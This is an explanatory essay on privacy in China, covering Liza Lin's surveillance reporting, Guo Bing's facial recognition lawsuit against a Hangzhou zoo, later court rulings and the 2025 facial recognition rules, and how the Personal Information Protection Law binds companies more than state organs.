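# Liza Lin on privacy in China: public unease, facial recognition lawsuits and the Personal Information Protection Law

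## Liza Lin's account of privacy and public unease in China

Liza Lin is a Singapore-born reporter who covers Chinese technology for *The Wall Street Journal*. She and her colleague Josh Chin wrote *Surveillance State* (2022), a book about how China's Communist Party uses cameras, personal data and artificial intelligence to govern. Lin thinks people in China dislike surveillance as much as anyone else, contrary to the common view, which Chin once held, that they do not much care about privacy. In her account, many of them have come to resent the abuse of their data, and the government responded with a law that binds companies far more than the state.

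China adopted the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) on 20 August 2021, and it took effect on 1 November. Its drafters modelled much of it on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The law defines personal information as recorded information related to an identified or identifiable person, excluding anonymised data. Personal information is sensitive if its leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property. Sensitive information includes fingerprints and the face data used in facial recognition, which is software that matches an image of a face to a stored one, either to confirm who someone is or to pick a person out of many. Whoever decides why and how to use personal information is its "handler" (some translators write "processor"). A handler may be a shop, an app company or a state organ, meaning a government body such as a ministry,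 a police bureau or a court. Some uses require separate consent, which a person gives to one specific use of data and not to a bundle of general terms. Courts must follow the judicial interpretations of the Supreme People's Court, which are binding instructions on how to apply a law.

### Lin's reporting and the book

Lin came to surveillance from business news. She spent nine years at Bloomberg before joining the Journal, according to Pan Macmillan's author page, *Liza Lin*, and lived in Shanghai for eight years, according to ChinaFile. In 2017 she was covering start-ups and tracking the money going into facial recognition, she told David Barboza (2022) in *Josh Chin & Liza Lin on How China Developed its ‘All-Seeing’ Surveillance*. A company called SenseTime invited the reporters to its office, where a wall-sized screen showed the street outside. Software drew a box around every pedestrian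 and car, with labels such as "red shirt" or "green Toyota". When describing who bought the technology, the staff first named social media companies, then police bureaus. Chin and Lin led a Journal series on state surveillance for the rest of that year, and it won a Gerald Loeb Award in 2018.

Lin later covered data use and privacy from Singapore. By April 2025 she was the Journal's technology reporter and editor for China (Roush, 2025, *WSJ's Lin named Knight Science Journalism Fellow at MIT*). She spent the following academic year on the Knight fellowship.

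Two Journal stories published under Lin's name in 2020 dealt with privacy in China. In January she reported that a face database on thousands of children from 20 Chinese schools was open to anyone on the internet. Boing Boing (2020) noted in its summary that half the schools were in historically Tibetan areas. In May, *China's Plan to Make Permanent Health Tracking on Smartphones Stirs Concern* (Lin, 2020) covered the city of Hangzhou and its pandemic app. Another reporter, Shan Li, wrote the Journal's 2019 story on Guo Bing, who sued a zoo over its face scans.

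Claims in the book also need careful attribution, because Lin and Chin divided the work. They explained the split to Kaiser Kuo in *The age of state surveillance*, an episode of the Sinica podcast. Chin covered Xinjiang, the north-western region where the state tracks and interns Uyghurs, along with Uganda, New York, Shenzhen and most of the elite politics. Lin covered Chinese and American technology companies, and Hangzhou, where the kinds of camera used in Xinjiang ease traffic and help ambulances reach hospital faster. They shared the chapter on privacy. China expelled Chin in early 2020, and the two finished the book from outside the country.

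Lin habitually checks what people tell her against documents. After a source told her that much of China's surveillance equipment came from Silicon Valley, she went through hundreds of government contracts that listed brands and specifications, as she explained to Beketova (2026), a student of science writing at MIT. Her claim about public feeling has weaker support than her work on supply chains, because such contracts can show what a police bureau bought but not how the people being filmed feel about it. To learn that, she and Chin had to rely largely on conversation, in a country where, by her account, people can be detained for talking to a journalist.

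### How awareness spread

When Kuo asked whether Chinese and Western ideas of privacy differ, Lin said the fundamental notion is the same, since "no one likes to be watched", but awareness differs. The idea of a right to privacy has been around in the West since the 1890s, when the American lawyer Louis Brandeis helped define it, whereas people in China have begun to work out what privacy means only in the last couple of decades. Chin added that the standard Xinhua dictionary had no entry for *yinsi* (privacy) until the 1990s, a story Kuo had always thought was a myth. Even if true, the missing entry would not show that people didn't mind being watched, and Lin's argument depends on distinguishing that feeling from the concept of privacy. A person can find a camera creepy for years before learning to call it a violation and blame someone for it.

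Awareness also varies with income and place. Lin told Kuo that people who really value privacy live mostly in the largest cities. She applied Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which food and safety come first, to much of the rest of the population, reasoning that someone worried about the next pay cheque has little attention left for data. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Josh Chin and Liza Lin* (2022), the two go further in a joint answer, saying that in huge swaths of the country it would be hard to find anyone who cares deeply about privacy.

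This argument is hard to test because it attributes complaints to a universal dislike of surveillance and a lack of complaints to low awareness or poverty. It needs cases in which people who had seemed indifferent learned what was happening to them and then objected.

Lin attributes public concern about privacy to the spread of cameras and apps that collect personal data. China became a cheap and excellent place to make hardware, so anyone could buy an internet camera for 80 or 100 yuan. At about the same time, apps such as WeChat, for messages and payments, and Taobao, for shopping, began generating data on every user. She put the number of surveillance cameras in the country at more than 400 million. (Her "half a million" in the conversation with Barboza must be a slip; passages from the book quoted in Alice Friedemann's *Book review of “Surveillance State”* give close to 350 million for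 the start of 2020.) Refusing to take part became awkward. South China Morning Post's *In China’s tech hub of Shenzhen, it’s hard to pay* describes a diner who gave up on a meal with friends because the restaurant's ordering system blocked her when she would not share personal data.

Personal data also leaked, which could alarm people whether or not they thought of privacy as a right. In 2016 reporters found that they could buy almost anyone's whereabouts, including hotel check-in times, for 700 yuan (about US$100). Two years later the artist Deng Yufeng filled a gallery in Wuhan with screens showing the names, telephone numbers, bank details and train tickets of thousands of people. *Mending China's Data Fences* (Andrews, 2019) reports that Deng had bought the data online for a few yuan a person.

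Lin told Kuo that state media play up data leaks from companies but are usually silent about leaks from government bodies. China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, has run stories about caches for sale that held people's taxi trips, purchases and WeChat contacts. Her example of a government leak is from 2022, when someone on the dark web offered for sale the personal data of about a billion people, taken from an unsecured Shanghai police database. According to Lin, the state press did not report it at all. The journalist Zack Whittaker, in an article reposted by Dissent (2022) as *A huge Chinese database of faces and vehicle license plates spilled online*, dated the leak to June and thought human error was the likely cause. Whittaker counted a billion records, which need not mean a billion different people. The leak was still larger than any company leak that Lin mentions,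 and CCTV shames private firms for the same kind of carelessness.

Kuo suggested another reason that Chinese anger falls on companies, which is that people are afraid to complain about the police but can safely complain about a search engine. Lin answered that it came down to censorship. The two explanations are compatible, but they have different implications. If censorship is the main reason, people do not know what the state does with their data and might object if they did. If the main reason is fear, they know and keep quiet, and polls will reveal little about their views. Chin emphasized the government's success in defining privacy as something that companies violate. The joint interview contains a similar point, that the authorities encouraged the new interest in privacy so long as it was directed at companies, when one might have expected them to censor it.

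### Qihoo's public cameras

Chin tells the best story of apparent indifference turning into anger. At a university event in Beijing, in 2016 as he recalls, he ran into the artist Xu Bing and learned that Xu was making a feature film entirely out of surveillance footage. Xu thought people in such footage behaved more naturally than any actor could. Friends at CCTV and in the Beijing police gave him some material, but never enough. Then a research assistant came across Water Drop, a website where the security software company Qihoo 360 streamed thousands of live scenes from its internet-connected cameras, in places ranging from apartment buildings to yoga studios. Xu began downloading the video in bulk and used it to make the film *Dragonfly Eyes*. Chin visited the site and found it hard to stop watching. He took it as a perfect example of how little Chinese people cared about privacy, because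 they were broadcasting their lives as entertainment.

In December 2017 a blogger named Chen Feifei visited venues whose cameras were livestreaming on a website run by Qihoo, which had given cameras away to restaurants and kindergartens. Caixin Global's *Firm’s Public Livestreaming Cameras Violate Privacy, Netizens Say* (2017) reports that she found many venues had posted no notice and some did not know they were being livestreamed. Sixth Tone's *Covert Restaurant Livestreams Spark Privacy Firestorm* describes a young woman and a middle-aged man eating together in a hot pot restaurant while strangers online attacked and speculated about them. The site also showed children's ballet classes and the inside of people's homes, and it plotted the cameras on a map, as TechNode (2017) described. Chen wrote a letter to Qihoo's chairman, Zhou Hongyi, asking him to stop watching. The letter spread immediately,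 and the company closed the site within about ten days.

Accounts conflict on whether the cameras streamed publicly by default. Chin remembers that they did. The China Project's *‘Please stop watching us’* (2017) summarises a company statement saying that streaming was off unless the owner switched it on, and that owners were instructed to tell their customers. Yet many owners said they had no idea that the pictures were public, according to BBC's *Chinese live streaming website shut down*. It seems unlikely that so many of them switched on a public stream without knowing it, unless someone else set up the cameras or the controls were very confusing. In either case, most of the people on screen had not agreed to anything. Chin had read the streams as exhibitionism, but they were largely the result of people not knowing that the pictures were public.

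This case supports Lin's argument, and Chin says it forced him and Lin to rethink privacy in China, but it has limits as evidence. The protest came from people who write and read long posts online, and nobody counted how many Water Drop viewers had simply enjoyed it. In the passages that Friedemann copied, Xu still believed that mainly well-educated people cared about privacy. The target was also a company, and the official newspaper *China Daily* reported the affair openly, in Cui (2017), *Businesses' use of livestreaming illuminates privacy concerns*. The contrast between that coverage and the silence over the Shanghai police fits the pattern Lin describes, although these are only two cases.

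### What the surveys measure

Surveys cover more people than a blogger's post does, but most of those that show public unease have weak designs. A newspaper in Guangzhou questioned 20,000 people in 2020. More than 60 per cent thought facial recognition was being abused in China, and about a third said they had lost privacy or property because their face data was leaked or misused. Both figures appear in Friedemann's notes from the book. In 2018 the China Consumers Association found that 85.2 per cent of the app users it surveyed reported leaks of their data. A national survey in 2016 drew more than a million responses, and 81 per cent of respondents had taken calls from strangers who seemed to know their personal details.

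Large numbers do not make these samples representative. The 20,000 people who answered a newspaper's questionnaire were almost certainly volunteers, and people with a grievance about face scans are more likely to volunteer. A survey of app users leaves out people who use few or no apps, who are probably the people Lin expects to care least. Respondents also have to guess at causes, since someone who gets a call from a stranger rarely knows who leaked their number. The figures are good evidence that leaks were a common experience, but weaker evidence of how many people nationwide were angry about them.

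By contrast, *Between Security and Convenience*, by Genia Kostka, Léa Steinacker and Miriam Meckel (2021), found that acceptance of facial recognition was highest in China and lowest in Germany. It used an online survey in those two countries, Britain and the United States, with samples that resembled each country's internet users. Both results can be true, since a person may welcome a camera in a railway station and loathe one in an estate agent's showroom, and the Guangzhou question about abuse did not ask respondents to choose between the two. Some respondents may also not have been candid, because anyone who suspects that the authorities can trace an answer has a reason to express approval of them.

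Lin's impressions agree with the favourable surveys more than one might expect. She told Chan (2022), in *The State of Surveillance in China*, that most Chinese people she and Chin spoke to before the Omicron variant arrived seemed generally happy with state surveillance. In *Chinese Surveillance*, she told Andrea Chalupa that the mood was closer to resignation, and that people assumed they had nothing to fear if they did nothing wrong.

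The pandemic strained that assumption, and this time people directed their anger at the state. Health codes on people's phones drew on location data and determined who could enter a mall or ride the subway. When Hangzhou officials proposed in May 2020 to make a version of the code permanent, internet users accused the city of exploiting the pandemic to monitor residents more, according to CCAS's summary of Lin's article, *PROPOSAL TO MAKE PERMANENT SURVEILLANCE OF MOBILE PHONE USERS*. The plan would have rated residents on their medical records and lifestyle choices, according to Sixth Tone's *City’s Plan for Permanent ‘Health Codes’ Sparks Online Backlash*. Clement Chen, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, told Lin that a new data law could help reassure the public about government agencies as well as companies.

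The worst abuse came two years later in Henan province, when the PIPL had been in force for more than half a year. Lin told Chalupa that officials there tried to stop a small protest over a bank by turning expected protesters' health codes red, the colour for a health risk. Those who travelled anyway went from the railway station into two weeks of quarantine.

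## Guo Bing's lawsuit and the facial recognition rules that followed

More than two years before officials in Henan misused health codes, Guo Bing sued Hangzhou Safari Park, a private business, over its use of his face. Guo is an associate professor of law at Zhejiang Sci-Tech University in Hangzhou. In April 2019 he paid 1,360 yuan for an annual pass to the park for himself and his wife. They gave the park their names, identity card numbers, photographs and fingerprints, and Guo agreed to enter by fingerprint. Lao Dongyan's *“人脸识别第一案”判决的法理分析* (2022), a critical study of the judgments, gives the fullest history of the case. Lao is a professor of criminal law at Tsinghua University and a prominent opponent of forced face scans.

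In July the park texted pass holders about activating facial recognition. On 17 October it told them that they must register their faces to enter, and that month it stopped using its fingerprint gates. Guo went to the park and found staff scanning visitors' faces with their own phones, as he recalled in Sixth Tone's *A Professor, a Zoo, and the Future of Facial Recognition in China*. He had already asked a friend in a prosecutor's office about a public interest suit, which prosecutors bring on behalf of many people, but the office did not take it up. The park refused him a full refund. He sued in the Fuyang District People's Court on 28 October 2019, a date that the Law Society of Ireland's *Law professor challenges facial recognition technology* (2019) confirms.

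Guo told the Journal's Shan Li that he wanted to raise awareness and bring about more regulation, so the refund was not really his aim. *The Reason Chinese Government Facial Recognition Is Spurring A Growing Backlash* (Low, 2019) reposts Li's story. Posts about the case soon drew more than 100 million views on Weibo, China's equivalent of Twitter, and many users called for a ban on collecting such data, according to Hong Kong Free Press. A newspaper published by the Ministry of Science and Technology criticised the park's "rash and rough attitude". This fits the pattern Lin describes, since the target was a zoo and not part of the state.

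The park soon retreated, at least in public. In China Daily's *Park alters entry rules following facial recognition tech lawsuit*, a staff member said that visitors could now choose between fingerprint and facial recognition. The staff member said the park had made the change because some visitors complained that the fingerprint readers were slow. The offer probably meant little, because the appeal court later treated the park as having stopped using fingerprints.

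### The first judgment

On 20 November 2020, the Fuyang court ordered the park to pay Guo 1,038 yuan and delete his facial data, including the photograph taken the day he bought the pass. The payment included 678 yuan for his losses under the contract and 360 yuan for travel. The 678 yuan is almost exactly half the price of the pass, which he had held for about half a year when the park changed the rules.

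Guo had bought entry by fingerprint, and the park switched to facial recognition while his contract was still running, despite his objection. The court found that this unilateral change breached the contract, according to China Justice Observer's *Guo Bing v Hangzhou Wildlife World* (2020). For the same reason, it rejected Guo's more ambitious request to declare the park's notice and text message invalid. Because he had never accepted the new terms, the court held, they were not part of his contract and had no legal effect on him. Lao explains that Guo therefore had no direct legal interest in having a court strike down the notice.

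The court also had to decide whether the park could collect the data. Chinese law required businesses to obtain consent before collecting personal information, and to collect it in a lawful, justified and necessary way. Lao explains that "justified" means the purpose must be specific, clear and reasonable, and "necessary" means the method must not intrude more than the purpose requires. The court thought that collecting either fingerprints or face data could meet these requirements at a zoo, because both confirm that the visitor is the pass holder and speed up entry. According to China Justice Observer's *China's First Facial Recognition Case* (2021), the park had told Guo about fingerprints before he paid, and he had agreed, but it had not told him about facial recognition, and entry by fingerprint did not require a photograph of his face. In an announcement quoted in South China Morning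 Post's *Chinese court orders wildlife park to delete facial recognition data*, the court said that taking the photographs had gone beyond what was legally necessary.

So the face data failed the test because this particular agreement did not call for it. A visitor who bought a pass after the change and had read a notice that the gate scanned faces could not have used the same argument. Xinmin Evening News' *看动物刷人脸* (2020) made this point within days, commenting that the judgment solved only Guo's own problem and did not find face scanning itself unlawful.

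Guo had also accused the park of fraud. This claim failed, and the courts' other findings suggest why. They held that the park had displayed its fingerprint requirement prominently and that Guo had then used his fingerprint on several visits, so it had not tricked him into providing it. The park had announced facial recognition openly, and he had refused it. His strongest argument concerned the photograph, which the park took without mentioning facial recognition. Guo told Wu, a reporter for the state broadcaster CGTN, that this was deception, but the courts treated it as collection beyond the agreed purpose, for which the remedy was deletion.

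### The appeal and the failed retrial

Both sides appealed, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court gave the final judgment on 9 April 2021. (China Justice Observer's second article opens by dating it to April 2020, but its case history has the right date. Ma (2021), in *Court upholds ruling in facial recognition case*, gets the ruling right but dates the filing of the suit a year late.) The court upheld the award of 1,038 yuan and the order to delete Guo's face data, and also ordered the park to delete his fingerprints. Guo had agreed to provide them, but the park no longer used them and so had no reason to keep them. This was a useful addition to the law because it meant that consent at the start did not entitle a business to hold data indefinitely.

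The appeal judges also took face data more seriously. They called biometric information sensitive because a leak could cause harm, including discrimination. The park argued that it had never turned Guo's photograph into facial recognition data. The court replied that the park had meant to do so, which went beyond the original purpose. It added that the park's messages asking him to activate the system showed a possible danger to his interests.

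Legal scholars disagree about how far the appeal judgment went. Lee and Zhou (2025), in *FRT Regulation in China*, read it as holding the park liable for using Guo's face data in its system without consent. Lao says both courts found a breach of contract but declined to find that the park had infringed any of Guo's rights. Lao's reading fits the judgment's wording better, since the passage she quotes refers only to a possibility and a danger.

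Neither court ordered the park to stop scanning other people's faces. Shen (2021) reports in *China's first facial-recognition lawsuit comes to an end* that state media announced people could now "bravely say no to facial recognition", but that the judges had not examined whether the park could turn away a visitor who refused. When a Sixth Tone reporter posed as a customer that April, an employee first said that face registration was compulsory for an annual pass, and dropped the requirement only when the reporter asked about going without it.

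Guo called a judgment that only ordered his own data deleted "basically a waste of paper". He wanted the court to strike down the compulsory clause for every pass holder, and he thought it had avoided doing so because of the effect on other businesses. To explain how the court managed this, he told Sixth Tone that he and the park both accepted that he had consented to face scanning, and that only the court denied it. This seems to contradict his own lawsuit, which had complained of collection without consent. But finding no consent let the court order deletion without deciding whether scanning visitors' faces was justified and necessary in the first place, which it would have had to decide if he had consented.

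Lao records that the Zhejiang High People's Court rejected Guo's application for a retrial, so the judgment of April 2021 stands. It is unclear how *Surveillance State* treats the case.

Lao's criticisms go further than Guo's. The courts accepted that Guo had a free choice because he could have bought single tickets, but these cost 220 yuan each, a poor substitute for a pass with unlimited visits. They accepted speed as reason enough to use biometrics, although a member of staff could have checked an identity card. They expected Guo to prove that the park kept his data badly, when only the park knew how it kept the data. They ordered deletion but refused his request for a third party to witness it, so he had to trust that the park had deleted the data. Lao concludes that a sensible person whose data is misused would put up with it, because suing costs far more than a plaintiff can win.

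In the courts' defence, Guo's claim was about a contract, and judges in such cases do not normally change the terms for customers who are not part of the case. China also had no general law on personal information when he sued. But the courts could still have read "necessary" more strictly, or asked the park to show how it protected the data, without ruling on anyone else's pass. Under Lao's strict reading, even the fingerprint gate might not have counted as necessary, whatever Guo had agreed to.

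Officials celebrated the result. According to Lee and Zhou, CCTV, working with the Supreme People's Court, named it one of the ten cases of 2021. They contrast it with Lao's campaign against a plan, announced in 2019, to sort Beijing subway passengers by facial recognition. She argued that the transport authority had no power to do this without a public hearing. Weibo suspended her account, and in 2022 the subway began using the system at several stations, although only for passengers who signed up. The subway could invoke public security more easily than the zoo could. Guo also had a contract to sue on, while Lao was objecting to a policy, so the contrast illustrates Lin's point about companies and the state but doesn't prove it.

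### Housing compounds and the 2021 interpretation

The first local rules came before Guo had won in court. In October 2020, Hangzhou published draft rules that would stop property managers from forcing residents to use fingerprints or face scans to enter shared facilities. TechNode's *Face recognition is creeping Chinese netizens out* (2020) reports that Nanjing ordered property sales offices to remove their facial recognition systems in late November, and that Tianjin announced restrictions on 1 December. Hangzhou adopted its final rules in August 2021, and they took effect on 1 March 2022.

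The Hangzhou draft cannot have been a response to the judgment, which came a month later. It may have owed something to the publicity, because the suit was a year old by then and famous in the city. But the draft dealt with people's homes, where residents had complaints of their own. The national Civil Code, with its chapter on privacy and personal information, also predates the judgment. (Lee and Zhou say that the legislature passed it during Guo's appeal. It did so on 28 May 2020, when the case was still before the Fuyang court.)

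The Supreme People's Court's judicial interpretation on facial recognition, *Provisions on Several Issues Concerning the Application of Law*, took effect on 1 August 2021. Under it, a business infringes a person's rights if it breaks the law in using facial recognition in a place such as a hotel, shopping mall or bank. If a building's manager makes face scans the only way in, a resident who objects can ask for another reasonable method, and courts must support the request. Victims can recover reasonable legal costs. According to China Justice Observer, a person can also ask a court to void a standard contract term that gives a business an irrevocable right to use face data without time limit and pass it on to others. The interpretation exempts some uses from liability, including some for public security.

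The interpretation came less than four months after Guo's final judgment, but there is little evidence that his case produced it. Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Facial Recognition Without Consent Is Illegal* (2021) describes a broader concern about misuse in public venues and housing compounds. In March 2021 CCTV's annual consumer rights programme had exposed shops whose cameras collected customers' faces without consent, and prosecutors in several places acted quickly. Guo credited the Civil Code and the broadcast for that change. He did, however, send legislators a proposal for stricter treatment of biometric data when they published the draft PIPL for comment. Only the money, the deletions and a great deal of publicity can safely be attributed to the suit. The publicity probably contributed to the later rules, but they had other causes and might well have come without him.

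The case of Gu Cheng, a tenant in Tianjin, showed the effect the interpretation could have. The managers of his apartment complex had used facial recognition at the entrance since February 2020. He let them collect his face data when he moved in, then objected repeatedly to having no other way to get inside. The district court dismissed his claim. It said he had no evidence of a leak or misuse, and it accepted the management company's argument that face scans were necessary to control the pandemic.

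In *顾城、兰州城关物业服务集团有限公司等民事二审民事判决书* (2022), the Tianjin No. 1 Intermediate People's Court reversed that decision on 18 May 2022. The court saw nothing unlawful in installing the system for residents who agreed to it, but held that the company could not refuse Gu an alternative by citing efficient management or the owners' committee's approval. It also found no evidence that pandemic rules required face scans. The court gave the company five days to delete Gu's face data and provide another way in, and ordered it to pay his 6,200 yuan in legal fees.

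Gu did better than Guo in two important respects. He won even though he had originally consented, and he obtained a practical alternative to the scanner. He also recovered his legal fees, which weakens Lao's argument that suing never pays, at least for tenants. But the remedy applied only to him. His neighbours could go on using the system, and any who disliked it would have to ask for an alternative themselves. The court did not grant his request for written proof of deletion, so he was no better able than Guo to check that his data had been deleted.

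Guo had wanted a public interest suit because such suits can reach further. In March 2021 prosecutors in the southern city of Jiangmen began proceedings over housing compounds that had collected residents' face data without explaining how they would store and use it. Duan and Tan (2024), who work at the Guangzhou Internet Court, discuss what they call the country's first civil public interest case on face data in *大规模个人信息侵权中非物质性损害的要件认定及救济导向*. In their account, a defendant may owe compensation for non-financial harm if the harm is significant and objective and the defendant's conduct caused the risk of a leak. The defendant can reduce the payment by repairing the damage in other ways, such as publicly describing its offence as a warning to others. A public interest suit spares victims from suing one by one, but it depends on a prosecutor deciding to act.

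### The 2025 measures

National rules specifically on facial recognition took effect on 1 June 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them jointly with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. China Daily's *Facial recognition concerns addressed* (2025) linked them to growing worries about privacy as the technology spread. Under the central provision of these rules, the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), a data handler may not make face scans the only way to verify identity if another method would serve the same purpose. The handler must offer a reasonable and convenient alternative to anyone who refuses a scan.

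A handler that relies on consent must obtain it separately, and people can withdraw it. The Chinese text also requires the consent to be explicit, but Georgetown University's English translation omits that word. Handlers must explain why they need the data and assess the risks beforehand. They must also keep face data on the scanning device and off the internet unless a law provides otherwise or the person separately agrees. Facial recognition equipment in public places must be necessary for public security and have clear signs. The measures ban such equipment inside hotel rooms, public baths, changing rooms and toilets.

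Once a handler stores facial data on 100,000 people, it has 30 working days to file details with the provincial internet regulator or a higher office. Biometric Update's *China toughens rules on private FRT while consolidating Beijing's digital rule* reports that 69 organisations in Beijing had begun filing. Handlers with data on fewer people don't have to file, but they must follow the other rules. This group would include most single shops and housing compounds, so the regulator may not know which of them hold facial data.

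The measures have wide exemptions. They do not apply to face data used for research and development or for training algorithms, which the Georgetown translators call a loophole. Any other national rule on verifying identity by face also overrides the rule on alternatives. The final text dropped several detailed provisions from the 2023 draft, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's guide *What You Need to Know When Using Facial Recognition Technology in China* (2025).

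The 2025 measures would have changed the main point of Guo's case by barring the park from making face scans compulsory, since it had used fingerprints for months and could have checked identity cards. The park could not have defended the scans by saying visitors wanted a faster gate, because the measures forbid businesses to coerce people into face verification on the grounds of better service. Guo and every other pass holder would have had a right to another way in, even if they had once agreed to a scan. The PIPL's consent rules had already strengthened his position from November 2021, but the 2025 measures cover his complaint almost word for word.

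It is less clear whether the park could have kept the scanners for visitors who preferred them. If its entrance is a public place, the equipment must be necessary for public security, and shortening a queue would probably not meet that test. But the rule on alternatives implies that businesses will still offer face scans to people who accept them. A regulator could tell a zoo to remove its scanners or, more leniently, let it keep them and add a second gate. That gate could use fingerprints, because the measures cover only faces. They would therefore not have helped Guo with his request that the Fuyang court also strike down compulsory fingerprinting.

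## What the Personal Information Protection Law demands of companies and of the state

Lin told Kuo that the PIPL protects consumers from "greedy corporates", including estate agents who scan people's faces as they enter a showroom. She said it also holds government agencies responsible for data leaks, but does not stop the national security agencies from gathering data or require them to disclose what they take. She told Chan that the law "gives an exception" for data collected for national or state security, and that it avoids penalising the state for how it collects and uses data. The Benton Institute's *China Passes One of the World's Strictest Data Privacy Laws*, a summary of a news report, also described the law as likely to curb technology companies but not state surveillance.

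No article states that exception explicitly. In the English text by Creemers and Webster (2021), *Translation: Personal Information Protection Law*, "national security" appears only in Articles 10 and 42, both times as something data users must not harm. The security agencies get their freedom from several general provisions, which together excuse state organs from asking people for consent and often from telling them anything. The same provisions also set limits on state organs, but Lin does not mention these limits.

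### What companies must do

Article 6 requires every handler to have a clear and reasonable purpose, collect only the personal information it needs for that purpose, and choose the method that affects people least. A courier, for example, needs a customer's address but not the contacts on the customer's phone.

A handler also needs one of the seven legal grounds in Article 13, the first of which is consent. A company can use data without consent if it needs the data to make or carry out a contract with the person, manage its staff under lawful labour rules, or meet a legal duty. The other grounds cover emergencies, news reporting in the public interest, information that is already lawfully public, and anything else that laws or administrative regulations allow. Future of Privacy Forum's *China's New Comprehensive Data Protection Law* (2021) points out that the list leaves out "legitimate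 interests", a ground that lets European companies use some data without consent if their reasons outweigh the effect on the person. A Chinese company that merely finds data useful therefore usually needs the person's consent to use it.

Consent must be informed, voluntary and explicit, and people can withdraw it. If the purpose or method changes, the company must ask again, as Guo's zoo would have had to when it switched from fingerprints to faces. Under Article 16, a company may not turn away customers who refuse or withdraw consent unless it needs the data to provide the product or service. This would have helped the Shenzhen diner who refused to share her data, since a restaurant doesn't need it to serve a meal. However, the company first decides what data it needs, and diners are unlikely to dispute that decision.

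The rules are stricter for sensitive personal information, which includes a person's biometrics, religion, health, bank accounts and movements, and everything about a child under 14. A company may handle such data only for a specific purpose, with sufficient need and under strict protection. It must explain why it needs the data and how using it may affect the person, and obtain separate consent, or a parent's consent for a child under 14. A company also needs separate consent to publish any personal information, pass it to another handler or send it abroad.

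Article 29 requires separate consent for handling sensitive data, but the last paragraph of Article 13 lifts that requirement whenever one of the other six legal grounds applies. Future of Privacy Forum also reads Article 29 as a rule only for handlers that rely on consent. The exception matters much more for the police, who have another ground for scanning faces, than for shops, which rarely do.

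People can see and copy the data a company holds about them, have it corrected, and have it deleted once the company has achieved its purpose or they withdraw consent. If deletion is technically difficult, the company may keep the data but must stop using it. A company that refuses a request must give its reasons, and the person can sue. Under Article 69, a handler that infringes someone's rights and causes harm must pay compensation unless it can prove it was not at fault. This rule addresses Lao's complaint about the burden of proof in Guo's case.

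For an ordinary violation, regulators can order a company to correct the problem, confiscate its illegal gains and suspend the app. If the company refuses to comply, they can fine it up to 1 million yuan. In grave cases the limit rises to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of annual turnover. The National People's Congress' English version, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), specifies the previous year's turnover. Regulators can also fine the responsible managers up to 1 million yuan each and bar them from senior posts for a time. The provision does not define a grave case or explain how to choose between the two limits, so regulators have considerable discretion over large companies.

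### What state organs must do

Article 33 applies the law to state organs, subject to the special rules in Articles 34 to 37. Jamie Horsley, a scholar of Chinese law, analysed the first draft in DigiChina's *How will China's Privacy Law Apply to the Chinese State?* (2021). She lists legislatures, courts, prosecutors, military commissions and government departments at every level among the state organs. The law therefore covers the police and the Ministry of State Security, which are government departments. Article 36 requires state organs to store personal information in mainland China, and Article 37 extends the rules to other bodies legally authorised to manage public affairs.

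The main limit on the state is Article 34, which requires state organs to follow the powers and procedures set out in laws or administrative regulations and not to go beyond what their statutory duties require. Horsley explains that this means laws passed by the national legislature and regulations issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, so a policy document is not enough. The Henan officials who misused health codes appear to have broken this rule, because a power to control disease does not include stopping a protest.

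How much the limit restricts state organs depends on how broadly statutes define their duties. Horsley thought the draft would leave state organs with broad authority to use personal information because their functions are broad. An agency with a wide duty to protect state security can claim that it needs a great deal of data. Lin is right that the limit would rarely constrain such an agency, though she goes too far if she means that the text sets no limit.

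Article 13 allows state organs to process personal data without consent when carrying out their statutory duties. They must still tell people about the data they use, except under Article 35 where laws or administrative regulations require secrecy or waive notice, or where notice would impede the organ's duties. The organ itself initially decides whether notice would impede its duties. Article 45 removes the right to see and copy data in the same circumstances, so a person whom the police have not told cannot find out by asking. This supports Lin's complaint about secrecy.

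The enacted law is looser in one respect than the draft Horsley analysed. The draft barred state organs from giving personal information to others, including other state organs, unless the person consented or the law authorised it. The final section on state organs has no such rule. The general article on sharing data does require separate consent, but Article 13 lifts that requirement for statutory duties. (Future of Privacy Forum's summary has state organs obtaining consent to share data with one another, subject to exceptions, which fits the draft better than the law as passed.)

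Lin's point about leaks is better supported. State organs have the same duty as companies to secure their data, and Article 57 requires any handler that suffers a leak to inform the regulator and the people affected. A handler that has effectively prevented harm need not inform those people, but the regulator can still order it to. The article has no secrecy exception of its own. The Shanghai police data went on sale about eight months after the law took effect, so on its face the law required the police to inform everyone in the database.

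The law's penalties for state organs are far weaker than those for companies. When a state organ breaks the rules, Article 68 requires its superior organ or a data protection regulator to order a correction and discipline the officials responsible. It provides for no fines or confiscation. One reason not to fine a police bureau is that the money would only move from one public account to another. But the article leaves the government to police itself. Lin's remark about avoiding penalties is therefore true of the agencies but not quite of the people who work in them. Horsley notes that China has prosecuted government staff, including police officers, for leaking or selling private information. Those prosecutions do nothing about agencies that collect too much of it.

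It is unclear whether a citizen can sue the state under the law. Article 69 makes any handler liable for the harm it causes, and Horsley thought this should allow claims against government departments. But when the Supreme People's Court added personal information disputes to its list of recognised lawsuits in December 2020, it did so only for suits against private parties. Chinese courts also cannot hear administrative cases about national defence or foreign policy, and they are reluctant to rule on national security. Horsley was even more doubtful about claims against legislatures and courts.

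### One face, three operators

Article 26 applies to cameras and identification equipment in public places, whoever runs them. The equipment must be necessary for public security and have clear signs, and the operator may use the images only for public security unless the person separately consents to another use. The article's effect depends heavily on who operates the camera. For example, a zoo, a property showroom and the police might all scan the same woman's face on the same day.

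Suppose a zoo's entrance gate compares a visitor's face with the photograph on her annual pass. The zoo needs her separate consent for the scan. It can't claim that its contract with her requires one, because staff could check the pass instead. Before the scan, it must tell her who is collecting the data, why the scan is necessary, how it may affect her, how long the data will be kept and how to exercise her rights. It may use the scan only to let her in. If she refuses, Article 16 of the law entitles her to enter another way, as the 2025 facial recognition measures now spell out. If she consents, she can later withdraw her consent and have the data deleted. If the zoo ignores her, she can complain to a regulator or sue, and the zoo risks a fine.

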